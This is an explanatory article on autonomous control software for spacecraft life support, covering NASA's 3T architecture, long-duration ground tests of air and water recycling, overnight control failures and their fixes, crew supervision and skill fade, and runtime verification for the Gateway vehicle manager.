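# Designing Unattended Life-Support Software Around the People Who Supervise It on Crewed Space Missions

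## Why space life support would run without anyone at the console

A spacecraft's life support system provides breathable air, drinkable water and a bearable temperature, and removes the crew's carbon dioxide and waste. Engineers usually call it ECLSS, for environmental control and life support system. Crews on short flights can carry most of what they need and throw the waste away. On long missions the supplies would weigh too much, so the equipment recovers water and oxygen from what the crew breathe out and excrete. This regenerative equipment runs day and night, and a person or software has to adjust it, monitor it and deal with its faults.

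On the International Space Station, the person at the life-support console is usually a flight controller in Houston. A crew bound for Mars would be too far away for this arrangement. Since the mid-1990s, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center have therefore developed control software that operates life-support hardware continuously without a person approving each command. Crew members would check on it a few times a day and step in when it could not handle a problem. The hard part of the design is keeping them able to understand and fix the system after weeks in which they have hardly had to intervene.

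### How the station's life support runs today

The station's life-support equipment forms a loop, which Chen, Reuland and colleagues trace machine by machine in *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (2025). Urine goes to a distillation unit. The distilled water joins moisture that other units condense from the cabin air, and a water processor filters and treats the mixture until it is drinkable. An oxygen generator then uses an electric current to split some of the clean water into oxygen and hydrogen. Flight controller Brendan Lutes said in NASA's podcast episode *Mission Control* (2025) that the station recovers up to 98 per cent of its water when everything works.

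Life-support machines depend closely on one another. The oxygen generator needs water from the water processor, and its inlet sends that water back as waste if it contains air bubbles. A blocked toilet can disturb water recovery, air quality and the heat balance at the same time. When one machine stops, a controller may therefore have to look for the cause two machines upstream.

Some control is already automatic. For example, an analyser measures the oxygen in the air, and a station computer can order more when the level falls. Most other work follows written procedures, which *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes in detail. NASA staff wrote them in Microsoft Word for people to read and carry out by hand. They cover jobs such as calibrating sensors, topping up oxygen, starting and stopping equipment, and tracing malfunctions.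 The procedure for activating the air-cleaning system is nineteen pages long. The first step is to check that the equipment rack has power. The controller goes through several levels of display pages to find a particular power switch, clicks a button to close it, and confirms that the reading sent back from the station shows it closed. The controller then goes through another set of pages to send the next command.

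The crew could carry out most of these procedures, but NASA leaves them to the ground wherever it can. In 2007 that required a full-time life support controller, a second engineer in a back room, and thousands of commands a year, roughly one every hour to every few hours. In a NASA study, *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, Badger (2018) reports more frequent commands, with people commanding the air and pressure equipment only minutes apart. Her count includes their confirmations of automatic actions, which may explain the difference. She also notes that all of the station's sensor data goes to the ground, where nearly all of the analysis happens.

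The division of labour was much the same at the end of 2024, when Lutes recorded his interview. His console team constantly monitors the air and the water balance. When a machine breaks, the team works out what has failed and what else the failure affects, then devises a workaround for the crew.

### What distance takes away

All this depends on the station being only a few hundred kilometres up, where controllers can reach it almost instantly. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the positions of the two planets, and a reply takes just as long. With Mars at its farthest, controllers would learn of a fault 22 minutes after it began, and even if they responded instantly, their response would take another 22 minutes to arrive.

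Controllers on Earth would sometimes have no signal from the spacecraft. Badger's study assumes a spacecraft in low orbit around Mars, which loses contact with Earth for about an hour of each two-hour orbit while it passes behind the planet. During a superior conjunction, when the Sun is between Earth and Mars, little or nothing gets through for two to three weeks. Even when the link is up, limited bandwidth means the ground would receive only part of the data that the station's controllers now depend on. Kortenkamp and colleagues expected control from the ground to become unwieldy as delays grew.

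Handing the procedures to the astronauts would not solve the problem, because a crew of a few people cannot also staff a console around the clock. Planners already fill a station crew's working day in five-minute steps, according to Nancy Bansbach, another controller in NASA's podcast.

How much the delay matters depends on the fault. *Time to effect* is the time from the first sign of a fault until it does serious harm if nobody acts. Badger estimates a closely related measure, "time to criticality", for the station's current life support. She then sets targets for a spacecraft that waits empty in Mars orbit, both for time to criticality and for the average time between commands from people.

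| Life support task | Time between commands, station | Time between commands, Mars target | Time to criticality, station | Time to criticality, Mars target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning and cleaning | Minutes | Days to months | Minutes (too much oxygen) to months | Hours to months |
| Pressure | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Water | Hours | Weeks to months | Minutes (leak) to weeks (poor quality) | Hours (leak) to months (poor quality) |

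The targets suit a vehicle with nobody in it, where temperature and humidity can drift further than a crew would tolerate. The figures for the station are more relevant to a crewed mission. If water quality declines slowly, Earth has weeks to advise, unless the Sun is blocking communication. A leak, or a build-up of oxygen that raises the risk of fire, may leave only minutes, so the person or system that responds must already be on board.

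### From watching to looking in

*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, published in 2002 by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes a possible replacement for *vigilant monitoring*, in which a person at a console watches the data continuously. Engineers at Johnson Space Center had relied on this method in earlier life support tests, where it took two eight-hour shifts a day, with frequent adjustments by hand. Schreckenghost's team had since built control software there and used it to run air and water equipment for months at a time.

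Under *supervisory monitoring*, the software does the work, and a person oversees it and steps in only when needed. An example is an engineer who lets software control the oxygen level but stays at the screen all day. Under *intermittent monitoring*, the supervisor checks the software occasionally and does other work in between. In Johnson's water test, the engineer on duty checked three or four times a day, including weekends. A long mission would need intermittent monitoring because it is the only kind of supervision that leaves the crew free to spend the day on other work.

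The software at Johnson was *semiautonomous*, meaning it could run alone most of the time but depended on people for some tasks and faults. Sensor calibration, for example, is done by hand, and it is hard to tell when a sensor needs it.

People also stepped in when there were faults. An *anomaly* is unexpected hardware or software behaviour, whether or not a procedure exists for it. The water equipment used a colony of microbes to break down impurities, and the microbes sometimes clogged it. Engineers cleared the clog with a manual procedure that stripped away a layer of the colony. A clog counts as an anomaly even though there was a procedure for it, and so does an unexplained computer failure.

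Until a person arrives, software can limit the damage by *safing* equipment, which means automatically putting it into a protected state, such as switching off pumps and heaters. The station's oxygen generator, for example, also produces hydrogen, which is dangerous when mixed with oxygen, so a sensor checks the outgoing oxygen for hydrogen. If the sensor detects any, the controller shuts the generator down and nitrogen flushes the hydrogen out of its lines, as Chen and colleagues describe. This kind of safing lengthens the time to effect but doesn't repair the fault. The generator stays off, the crew live on oxygen from another source, and someone still has to find out how the hydrogen got through.

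### What people lose when software does the routine work

Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted to free engineers from routine tasks for work that people do better, not to replace them. But they concluded that automation makes the remaining human work harder, "because the human is less involved in routine day-to-day operations". They wrote that such a person might be less aware of what the system is doing and could lose the skill of responding to anomalies through lack of practice. They reported no measurement of either effect. Their tests mainly showed that the software was reliable and worth having, so at this point the claim rests on engineering judgement.

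Awareness and skill are easy to confuse because the same change in working life threatens both. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and being able to predict what will happen next. It concerns the current state of the machinery, so an astronaut who checked the oxygen generator at breakfast does not know what it has done since, however expert she is. After weeks of hurried checks, she may be *out of the loop*, no longer following what the automated system is doing and slow to take over from it. Designers can give her the information she lacks through a display that summarizes what has happened since her last check or a message that alerts her when something changes.

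*Skill fade* is the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice. An astronaut may see on her screen what has gone wrong and still make mistakes in the repair, because she last rehearsed it a year ago on Earth. A better display of the oxygen level will not help her much. She needs practice before the fault occurs, or step-by-step guidance while she deals with it.

Routine work used to protect people partly against both losses. Working through nineteen pages of commands by hand is tedious, but it teaches a person where the switches are and what a normal reading looks like. Three or four checks a day provide some of that familiarity, but nothing is wrong on most of them, so they give almost no practice in handling faults.

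Distance from the hardware can weaken awareness further. Schreckenghost and colleagues pointed out that remote supervisors miss what they would notice beside the equipment. Astronauts have an advantage over engineers in offices because they live among the fans and pumps and may hear a change in the noise.

### A crewed vehicle and an empty one

Here "unattended" means that the software runs with nobody at the console while the crew are aboard but asleep, exercising or busy with an experiment. NASA uses the term "dormancy" for a different case, in which a vehicle stands empty between crews. Badger and her contributors studied dormancy in a spacecraft that waits in Mars orbit while its crew work on the surface, during a stay at Mars of roughly 500 days.

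"Dormant" is a poor description of a spacecraft while its crew is away, because most of its subsystems keep running in the same mode as before. Life support is the exception, since no one is aboard. The oxygen supply shuts off, and nitrogen alone maintains a minimum pressure. The water recovery equipment is flushed, treated against microbes, and then left off. Fans and air monitors keep running, partly so that the returning crew will know whether the air inside is breathable.

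In the study, time to criticality and the reduced awareness that comes with signal delay and narrow bandwidth did most to create a need for autonomy. Both factors also apply to a crewed vehicle, but they work differently there. Although many faults matter less in an empty spacecraft, nobody is there to close a valve by hand, and many of the station's emergency procedures depend on the crew for such tasks. A crewed vehicle has people to do this work, but its life support is running in full, and a failure directly threatens them.

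Badger is concerned about the awareness of controllers on Earth, whom the data cannot reach in time. Astronauts a few metres from a display could have all the data and still not know what is going on, because they have had no time or reason to look. More bandwidth would help only the controllers. Badger's main proposal is an onboard manager that could assess the whole vehicle, respond to faults, plan and issue commands. It would reduce the need for Earth with or without a crew aboard, but a crew would have one more piece of automation to keep track of.

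NASA had meant to rehearse dormancy on Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, but in March 2026 it announced that it would pause Gateway "in its current form" and build a base on the Moon's surface. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026) noted that Administrator Jared Isaacman was careful not to call the station cancelled. In October NASA (2026) confirmed that it is aiming for a crewed Moon landing in 2028, with a first crewed flight to Mars still a later goal. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts, new lunar missions* (Dinner, 2026) reported in November that work on the base's infrastructure will continue to 2032. A signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second, so delay alone would not stop Houston from running life support there much as it does on the International Space Station, but it would on a flight to Mars.

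## How the control software runs for months on its own

The software that ran the life-support tests at Johnson Space Center, called 3T for its three tiers, began as a robot controller. Until the mid-1990s, its builders had used it on robots that never ran for more than a few hours. A water processor has sensors, pumps and valves, so the builders treated it as a robot that stays in one place. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) gives the fullest account of how 3T works and what it took to keep it running.

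### Planner, sequencer and skill manager

The top tier is a planner. A person gives it a goal, and it produces a schedule of tasks that would achieve the goal. The middle tier, the sequencer, holds a library of procedures. When a task is due, the sequencer picks the procedure that fits the current state of the hardware and breaks it into single actions, such as turning one valve. The bottom tier, the skill manager, carries out these actions. A "skill" in 3T is a short program that operates or reads a piece of equipment.

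Information also travels upward. The skill manager turns sensor signals into events, such as a valve reaching its position. The sequencer uses these events to determine whether a task has succeeded, and the planner updates its plan accordingly. Planning is slow because it takes a lot of computing, so this arrangement separates it from work that must happen immediately, such as adjusting a pump.

In the water test, control at the bottom was nearly continuous, and the skill managers sent out readings every 15 seconds. The sequencer saved a record of the whole system's state every 30 seconds, and a scheduler that engineers later added at the top ran once an hour. Soon after the 1997 air test, Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, asked for a planner that could handle decisions from minutes to years ahead,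 because the choice of crops affects the oxygen supply long after sowing.

3T can run alone largely because of *cognizant failure*, the principle that each tier checks whether it is achieving what it should and passes the problem to the tier above when it is not. If the skill manager can no longer hold a pressure at the required level, it notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries other procedures and, if none works, puts the equipment in a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan that doesn't use that equipment.

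*Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes a hypothetical lunar base whose software combines 3T with mathematical models of the equipment. The machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air starts to draw more power, and its controller compensates by lowering the heater temperature slightly and adjusting the blower and pumps. By day ten the machine has a restricted outlet line and a leak, and clearing the stored carbon dioxide will take a day longer than planned. The sequencer has no procedure to make up the delay, so the problem goes to the planner, which schedules a repair and postpones a spacewalk. The commander objects because the spacewalk includes an experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth and Moon, a constraint missing from the planner's data. The final plan keeps the spacewalk,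 postpones the repair, and cancels the crew's exercise in the meantime.

Cognizant failure catches only failures that somebody thought to check for. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, wrote that the software performed well in routine, well-understood operations but failed in situations its programmers had not coded for. Programmers and life-support experts then had to add the missing knowledge by hand, which was expensive.

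### One valve command, step by step

One of the machines in the water test was a reverse-osmosis unit, which cleaned water by forcing it at high pressure through a membrane. The water left behind grew saltier, and about every four and a half hours the unit had to flush this brine to the next machine, a step the engineers called a purge.

Either the planner or a person can add a purge to the sequencer's agenda as a task. The sequencer then looks up the procedure and chooses the version that suits the current valve positions. One version has five steps: start the feed pump, stop the recirculation pump, turn the outlet valve to "reject" to relieve the pressure downstream, turn the process valve to "purge", and turn the outlet valve to "tank".

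At the fourth step, the sequencer checks whether the process valve is already at "purge" and, if so, moves to the next step. Otherwise it activates the valve skill, which sets one of three electrical lines high and the other two low. The valve takes three or four seconds to turn. Three more lines indicate its position, and when only the "purge" line reads high, the skill manager sends the sequencer an event. The sequencer then switches the skill off and goes to the next step.

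If the confirmation does not arrive before a timer runs out, the step fails. The procedure that Bonasso and colleagues published contains only one method of turning the valve, so an alternative has to come from the larger procedure that called it. If the library contains no alternative, the sequencer puts the unit into a safe state and a person has to find out what happened.

When a confirmation is missing, the valve may be stuck, the sensor may have failed, or the equipment may just be slow. Slowness was a common cause in the water test, where some equipment took minutes to respond. The oxygen concentrator needed a minute and a half to come up to speed, and the evaporator's heaters needed five minutes. Over the months, some devices slowed by a few seconds, and procedures with fixed time limits began to fail on equipment that still worked. The engineers became good at recognizing this "activation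 drift".

Hardware choices also limit what the software can confirm. When the team was designing the biological water processor in 1999, its manager chose cheap pumps that gave no speed signal. The control engineer could infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump was working, but only three to five minutes after the command. The team accepted the delay because pressure would not build up dangerously in that time.

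### How one stopped unit idled the other three

The water test linked four units. In the biological processor, microbes broke down organic matter and ammonia. The reverse-osmosis unit then removed salts and other inorganic compounds. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine by blowing hot air across a wet wick and condensing the vapour. A post-processor polished the water from the reverse-osmosis unit and the evaporator with ion-exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps.

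If high pressure shuts down the reverse-osmosis unit, the post-processor loses its main supply. The evaporator then sends it condensed water from the evaporator's own tank, as it does whenever the reverse-osmosis unit is not delivering. When that tank runs dry, pressure at the post-processor's inlet drops, which turns off its lamps and oxygen concentrator and puts it in standby. The evaporator is no longer receiving fresh brine, so it also goes into standby once its reservoir is empty.

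The reverse-osmosis unit normally draws water from a small vessel in the biological processor upstream, whose controller varies the speed of a feed pump to keep the vessel half full. When the unit stops drawing water, the level rises and the controller slows the pump until it also stops.

Each unit responded to its own pressures and levels without orders from a central program, so the engineers didn't have to write a plan for every combination of failures. They still had to write more code than separate units would have needed. The procedure for the evaporator's condensate pump had two methods when the evaporator ran alone. Once the evaporator joined the other units, the engineers had to rewrite both methods and add five more. But after an orderly standby, a person who checks the system some hours later finds four idle units, only one of which has a fault, and has to work out which one stopped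 first.

### The air test of 1997

In the air test, four people lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment recycled the air for the other three. 3T moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's chamber, the wheat chamber, an airlock and several pressurized tanks. It ran from 6 October to 19 December 1997, and Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian count 73 days of that as uninterrupted.

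During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days. It used oxygen much faster than people do, so the tanks had to hold enough before each burn. It also produced carbon dioxide, which the wheat could absorb. The planner scheduled the burns around the wheat's planting and harvest, and changed the gas settings in the airlock for each burn. Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues reported in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (1998) that the software handled normal operation and the anomalies its designers had expected, leaving people only the exceptional or novel cases.

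The clearest result is the saving in console time. The two daily shifts of the earlier tests come to 112 hours a week, assuming one person per shift, seven days a week. Schreckenghost and colleagues give the hours for each kind of work in the air test, from which a weekly total follows:

| Work at the console | Hours each time | Frequency | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine support | 6 to 8 | Weekly | 6 to 8 |
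| Waste incineration | 6 | Every 4 days | 10.5 |
| Planting and harvest | 3 | Every 16 to 24 days | About 1 |
| Total | | | About 17 to 20 |

The total is for weeks with incineration, assuming that each planting and harvest was one session. In other weeks it falls to about 7 to 9 hours. Even the weeks with incineration took less than a fifth of the earlier time.

The earlier tests involved different equipment, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the software. Other life-support equipment in the air test still needed people, and Bonasso and colleagues recall staff keeping watch in the control room around the clock in three shifts. The test therefore showed that the software needed little attention, but not that engineers would trust it to run unattended.

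### The water test of 2001-02

The water test did test that trust. It had no crew, but volunteers supplied real urine and water from showers and hand-washing. The software handled more than 200 sensors and actuators. The control engineers set a goal of running unattended 95 per cent of the time, partly to get their colleagues used to the idea. The water team's manager was cautious because a failing power supply had killed the microbes overnight during trials in 2000. For the first weeks of January 2001, someone from the test team had to be present at night and on weekends, but from February the system ran with nobody there.

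The team soon found that the ion-exchange beds lasted longer than expected, so in March they cut the beds to a third of their size and restarted the test. They ran the system with waste loads for two or four people, for 18 or 24 hours a day. The main test ended on 25 December, but the equipment kept running until April 2002 for a separate study of antibiotics.

Bonasso and colleagues report that the control software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75 per cent. The total is 282 days, which fits the period from the March restart to 25 December. The remaining 84 hours average about nine hours a month over that period. Bonasso and colleagues give "on the order of only 6 hours", which would be right if they had divided the 84 hours by the fourteen months from February 2001 to April 2002, but they do not show the calculation. Nine hours a month is still a good result for experimental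 equipment. The percentage describes only the control software; the water hardware was less dependable, and its failures halted the system about 25 times during the test.

Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to a space mission. The engineers who checked on the software had built it, so they understood it far better than an astronaut would. There was also no automated planner for most of the test. The four units needed so little coordination that the sequencer could manage them, with engineers making the top-level decisions.

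The same group had already used the two lower tiers to control an earlier biological processor for 450 days. It later used a redesigned control system on a water distillation unit in an 18-month readiness test (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Kowing, 2007, *Distributed, Embedded Control for Life Support Development*).

### The work that stayed with people

Sensor calibration stayed manual in both tests. Each sensor had an equation that converted its electrical signal into a pressure, flow or other quantity. When the sensor drifted, an engineer had to notice, work out a new equation and put it into the code. In 2001 Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian complained that this meant stopping the control software, changing its parameters by hand and restarting it. The new design used in the water test gave each unit its own skill manager, which shortened the interruption to seconds and limited it to one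 unit.

The system also needed repeated tuning. The reverse-osmosis membrane had to be cleaned regularly by reversing the flow, at first after every eight cycles. When water quality began to decline towards the end of that interval, the team experimented for over a week and a half before settling on every four cycles. The interval changed again with new membranes and new test configurations, sometimes as often as every month. Engineers could suspend part of the automation and give commands by hand to tune a process or maintain a machine.

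Other chores had more to do with the test set-up than with life support. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that engineers copied data logs to a central computer three times a week because the computers lacked a suitable connection. During the air test, the engineers also had to start the incinerator's software and reconnect its data before each burn. Better interfaces could probably remove this work, but calibration and tuning are needed because equipment changes as it ages.

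The software took over one manual job, clearing microbial clogs from the biological processor, at the users' request. The microbes lined eight long coiled tubes, and staff cleared a tube by turning its airflow up to maximum for several minutes. As the microbes matured, the tubes needed clearing more often, and staff had to come in at night and on weekends. Sometimes they forgot or came late, and a tube clogged. About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the processor asked whether 3T's top tier could do the job.

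The control team wrote a scheduler that compared the pressure in each tube with a limit every hour. It ranked the tubes by pressure and time since their last clearing, then ran the same airflow procedure the staff had used. Staff could change the limit for each tube. Near the end of the test, the scheduler was clearing one tube an hour, day and night, and a few tubes still needed help by hand. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the processor would not have stayed viable through the second half of the test without the scheduler. The scheduler was simple, but it did more work than the staff could have kept up with, so a crew that lost it could not practically have done the job by hand for long.

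### A manager for a whole vehicle

More recent NASA software divides the work in a similar way but handles faults differently. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype Vehicle System Manager for the Gateway station. The prototype has a planner and an executive, which carries out tasks much as 3T's sequencer does. A separate fault manager checks incoming data for abnormalities, identifies the fault that would explain the results, and works out what the vehicle can no longer do. Another program oversees these components and requests a new plan when a fault makes the old one unworkable.

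In 3T, the procedure that turns a valve also checks that the valve has turned. In the Gateway prototype, the executive reports every recovery task as a success, whether or not it fixed the fault. The overseeing program then waits for the fault manager's next messages to learn whether the fault remains. After three failed attempts, it treats the fault as permanent.

The prototype also distinguishes a fault from its consequences. In the test case, a spacecraft's main engine had two independent control paths. Losing one path left the engine usable, so the plan did not change. Losing both forced a switch to weaker engines, which turned a 4-minute burn into an hour-long one and disrupted the timing of later tasks. The distinction would also help a supervisor, since losing a backup is less urgent than losing the engine. The prototype replanned correctly in all seven scenarios that Aaseng and colleagues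 tried, but the conditions were favourable because it started from a ready-made plan and each fault had a single identifiable cause. None of the scenarios involved life support.

*Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) describes the plan for developing the real manager. At launch it would mainly handle faults and keep the vehicle safe, and would plan only as much as that required. Later versions would run the station, even with faults, for up to 21 days without support from the ground, which is about as long as the Sun can block communication with Mars. NASA paused Gateway before any of this software had flown.

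### The case against automating the station

Nothing like 3T controlled life support on the International Space Station in 2019, when Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center reviewed five decades of attempts to automate such equipment. Designers had first expected a central computer to adjust the settings of each machine's own controller, but they judged this infeasible in the early 1990s, according to *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019). NASA's 2004 specification for the station's water system still required automatic fault detection and recovery, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too hard to implement.

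Jones thinks reliability should come before advanced control, because the station's machines fail often and are difficult to maintain. Jones adds that central control may not be necessary. In the first closed-chamber test with people, in 1966, the chamber held enough air that oxygen and carbon dioxide did not need close control. The station still uses separate controllers like the ones in that test. In a 2003 paper, Jones and a colleague had already argued that advanced control adds complexity without a demonstrated gain in reliability. Jones would rather adopt what other industries develop than pay for special research, because carmakers have refined their automation over decades and about a billion vehicles, while only one life support system of this kind is in operation.

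The tests at Johnson support part of this argument. Simple local rules put the water units safely into standby without a planner, and no planner could have kept a worn-out pump running. But the air test did need coordination, because the incinerator, the wheat and the crew all drew on the same gases. Jones accepts that systems with tighter recycling and smaller reserves would need more capable control, and that automated planning saved operators time in ground tests.

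Large reserves can even be a reason to automate. When NASA was planning Space Station Freedom, the forerunner of the International Space Station, Dewberry argued in *The Environmental Control and Life Support System Advanced Automation Project Phase 1* that slow life-support processes suit advanced software because they give it more time to work out a response and to detect or prevent faults.

Doing without central automation was reasonable for a station because controllers in Houston could do the work instead. A crew on the way to Mars could not rely on those controllers in the same way. More reliable pumps would need fewer repairs, but the crew or onboard software would still have to give the routine commands.

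## What goes wrong while nobody is watching

The control failures that did the most damage to Johnson's water equipment happened at night. Engineers made their last check at about 11 pm and the laboratory staff arrived at 4 or 5 am, so a fault that began just after the check could develop for five or six hours. The microbes in the biological processor could survive about that long without waste water flowing. Bonasso and colleagues describe what failed and how they changed the software afterwards.

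### A power supply that starved the microbes

In the spring of 2000, during trials of the biological processor and the reverse-osmosis unit, the power supply for a rack of control computers began to fail. The computers occasionally reset, which set the pump speeds to zero and cut off the microbes' supply of waste water. When this happened after the 11 pm check, staff found the colonies dead the next morning. After the first such night, they needed two weeks to establish new ones.

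The damage was obvious in the morning, but the engineers could not easily tell what had caused it. Once they restarted the software, it ran for days before the next reset, so they had few chances to observe the fault. Over the project they replaced almost every computer in the control system. Failed disks and memory were easy to find and repair, but a power supply that worked most of the time was much harder to identify.

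### How a bad data packet ruined the membranes

Freed, Bonasso and colleagues explain in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that about every six weeks, a corrupted data packet reached the control software from Johnson's wider computer network. The packet stopped the sequencer from reading its messages, which piled up in the server that passed data between programs. After about an hour, the server crashed. The crash took down every program connected to the server, including the skill managers that operated the hardware and the programs that logged the data. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings.

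On two nights those settings caused damage. On one, the evaporator's condensate pump happened to be on. It emptied its tank and then pushed air into the post-processor's ion-exchange beds, which staff had to repack by hand. On the other, the biological processor's feed pump was running slowly because its controller was correcting a water level, and it stayed slow once the controller was gone. The reverse-osmosis unit drew water from the vessel between them faster than the pump replaced it, emptied the vessel, and sucked air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

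On both nights, the pumps worked as commanded. The commands were correct when the software sent them but needed changing soon afterwards.

The engineers responded by adding a *watchdog timer*, which triggers an action when an expected signal fails to arrive. Each skill manager put its own unit into a safe state if it received no message from the sequencer for five minutes. The evaporator's skill manager switched off the heaters and the condensate pump. The biological processor's skill manager isolated its unit from the others, stopped the pumps that moved water in and out, and sent a warning to the engineers' screens.

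Five minutes was soon enough because the skill managers normally kept running for about an hour after the sequencer stopped. The engineers installed the timers shortly after they restarted the test in March 2001, and network failures did no more damage. But a watchdog of this kind detects only missing messages, so it would not react to a sequencer that kept sending the wrong commands. It also would not have saved the microbes in 2000, when the computers running the skill managers were themselves resetting.

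### Restarting after a power cut

The building lost power five or six times during the test. Each time, the pumps stopped and the valves stayed where they were. By then the staff had learned to revive the microbes after up to six hours without feed, so the power cuts did little lasting harm. The hard part was restarting four connected units that had each stopped partway through a different job. Hardware failures that halted the system caused the same problem.

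The sequencer saved a log every 30 seconds, which let it resume an interrupted phase after a restart. For example, if the reverse-osmosis unit had stopped twenty minutes into the phase in which it concentrates brine, the sequencer read this from the log. It also checked the present state of the hardware, because a valve might have moved since the last entry. It then moved any valves that were out of position, confirmed that the right pumps were on, set the phase timer to twenty minutes and carried on.

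### Faults that build up over weeks

A program "leaks" memory when it keeps taking up memory without releasing it. Bonasso and colleagues found leaks in all the software they had developed and installed in the laboratory. Each leak was too small to notice in ordinary debugging, but the losses added up over weeks of continuous running. They advised measuring memory use for several days before delivering a program, since a steady loss shows up well before the memory runs out.

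Pressure sensors, flow meters, a humidity sensor and the evaporator's blower also deteriorated slowly, often with symptoms that came and went. The reverse-osmosis unit's main feed pump eventually failed and halted the test. For the first six months, neither the water engineers nor the control engineers had enough experience to tell whether a problem was in the hardware or the software. They had few tools for catching intermittent events, so each time one occurred they added code to trace the problem and then studied the results.

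The data logs could also miss events. They recorded readings every five minutes, but cleaning the reverse-osmosis membrane took four minutes at most, so many cleanings never appeared. The engineer responsible for the unit needed to count them, so the control team wrote a detector that looked for cleanings in the 15-second data and put a yes-or-no flag in the five-minute log. A brief fault could have gone unrecorded in the same way, and nobody would have known to write a detector for it.

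Researchers at the University of California, Davis, are studying a slow fault of this kind in equipment that removes carbon dioxide. The material that absorbs the gas loses capacity when moisture gets in, and a leak could let moisture in unnoticed while a habitat is empty. The university's *NASA Environmental Control and Life Support System* describes a testbed that deliberately lets in humidity to collect data for predicting the decline.

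### How the water team lost trust in the software and regained it

After the first colony died in 2000, the water team assigned people to monitor the control system around the clock. Resets then became more frequent over a weekend, and the team took both units "off controls", leaving the pumps and valves at fixed settings with no software adjusting them. The units lost the software's protection against hardware faults, but the team reasonably judged, after what they had seen, that a hardware failure was far less likely than another control failure.

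Replacing the power supply did not restore the staff's confidence. They waited two weeks before putting the units back under software control, and kept the round-the-clock shifts for another two weeks, until the software detected a failed pump in the biological processor. Detecting one failure is weak evidence of reliability, and the new power supply was a better reason to expect no more resets. But the detection showed the staff that they had given up automatic fault detection by running the equipment manually.

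When all four units started in January 2001, the control engineers wanted them to run unattended 95 per cent of the time, which would have left about eight attended hours a week. The water team's manager moved towards this target in stages, first letting the control engineers monitor remotely during the working week. Bonasso and colleagues write that nobody had to stay overnight after a month, whereas Freed and colleagues say three months. The longer figure may come from a related arrangement, since both accounts report that test engineers wanted to be able to command individual pumps and valves during the first three months.

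Freed and colleagues argue for the same gradual approach in spaceflight. A mission manager might first let software adjust the timing of planned actions, then their order, then the method, and only later the choice of goals. They also credit the watchdog timers and quick restarts with building trust in the water test. Several of them had worked on the software, and there was no comparison group, so their account cannot establish which change increased trust. Long experience is also a limited basis for trust, because it covers only conditions in which the software has already run.

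### When an assumption stops being true

One calculation in the water test gradually became wrong as the equipment aged. The post-processor's software tracked the average amount of organic carbon in the water it had delivered to the product tank. When a reading was too high, the software sent the water back for another pass and did not update the average until delivery resumed. These interruptions were few and short early in the test. As the evaporator's wicks and the reverse-osmosis membranes deteriorated, the interruptions became longer and more frequent, and the average became less accurate.

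The code still ran as written, but its programmers had in effect assumed that interruptions would be brief, which was no longer true. The engineers corrected the calculation by moving part of it to the sequencer, which could read the flow from the other units and work out how much water would have reached the tank. But people had to notice the problem first. Software can detect that it is outside its design conditions only if somebody has written those conditions down in a form it can check.

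Testing before launch cannot replace such checks. Freed and colleagues describe Remote Agent, control software that flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe. NASA had planned for it to run the spacecraft for the whole mission but gave it only partial control for two weeks. Before the flight, analysts examined part of the software with *model checking*, which searches all the states a model of a program can reach. They found several timing errors that testing had missed. A similar error in a different part then appeared in flight and caused a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another and none can continue.

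### Contracts that software checks as it runs

Engineers on Gateway's Vehicle System Manager, the prototype for running a whole station, planned to keep checking the software during the mission. They wrote *assume-guarantee contracts*, each of which pairs an assumption about conditions with a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption is true. A separate program, R2U2, checks the contracts against spacecraft data. An earlier version was small enough to fit into spare space on the chip controlling the knee of Robonaut 2, a NASA robot.

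This method is called runtime verification. The monitor receives a stream of time-stamped data and a requirement written in formal logic, and returns a verdict for each time step. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), runtime verification is the only formal verification technique that can run while a system is in use.

Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, give a small example. Three tasks, A, B and C, share a resource R, which could be a pump. The contract is that if R is active, exactly one of the tasks is using it:

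R active ⇒ exactly one of A, B and C active

| Time step | R active | A active | B active | C active | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No | True |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | True |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | Inactive |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | False |

At step 2 the resource is off, so the contract does not apply. At step 3 two tasks use the resource at once, so the guarantee has failed. Guarantees can also include time limits, such as a deadline for an action to finish. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes how part of the manager feeds data to R2U2 and responds to its verdicts.

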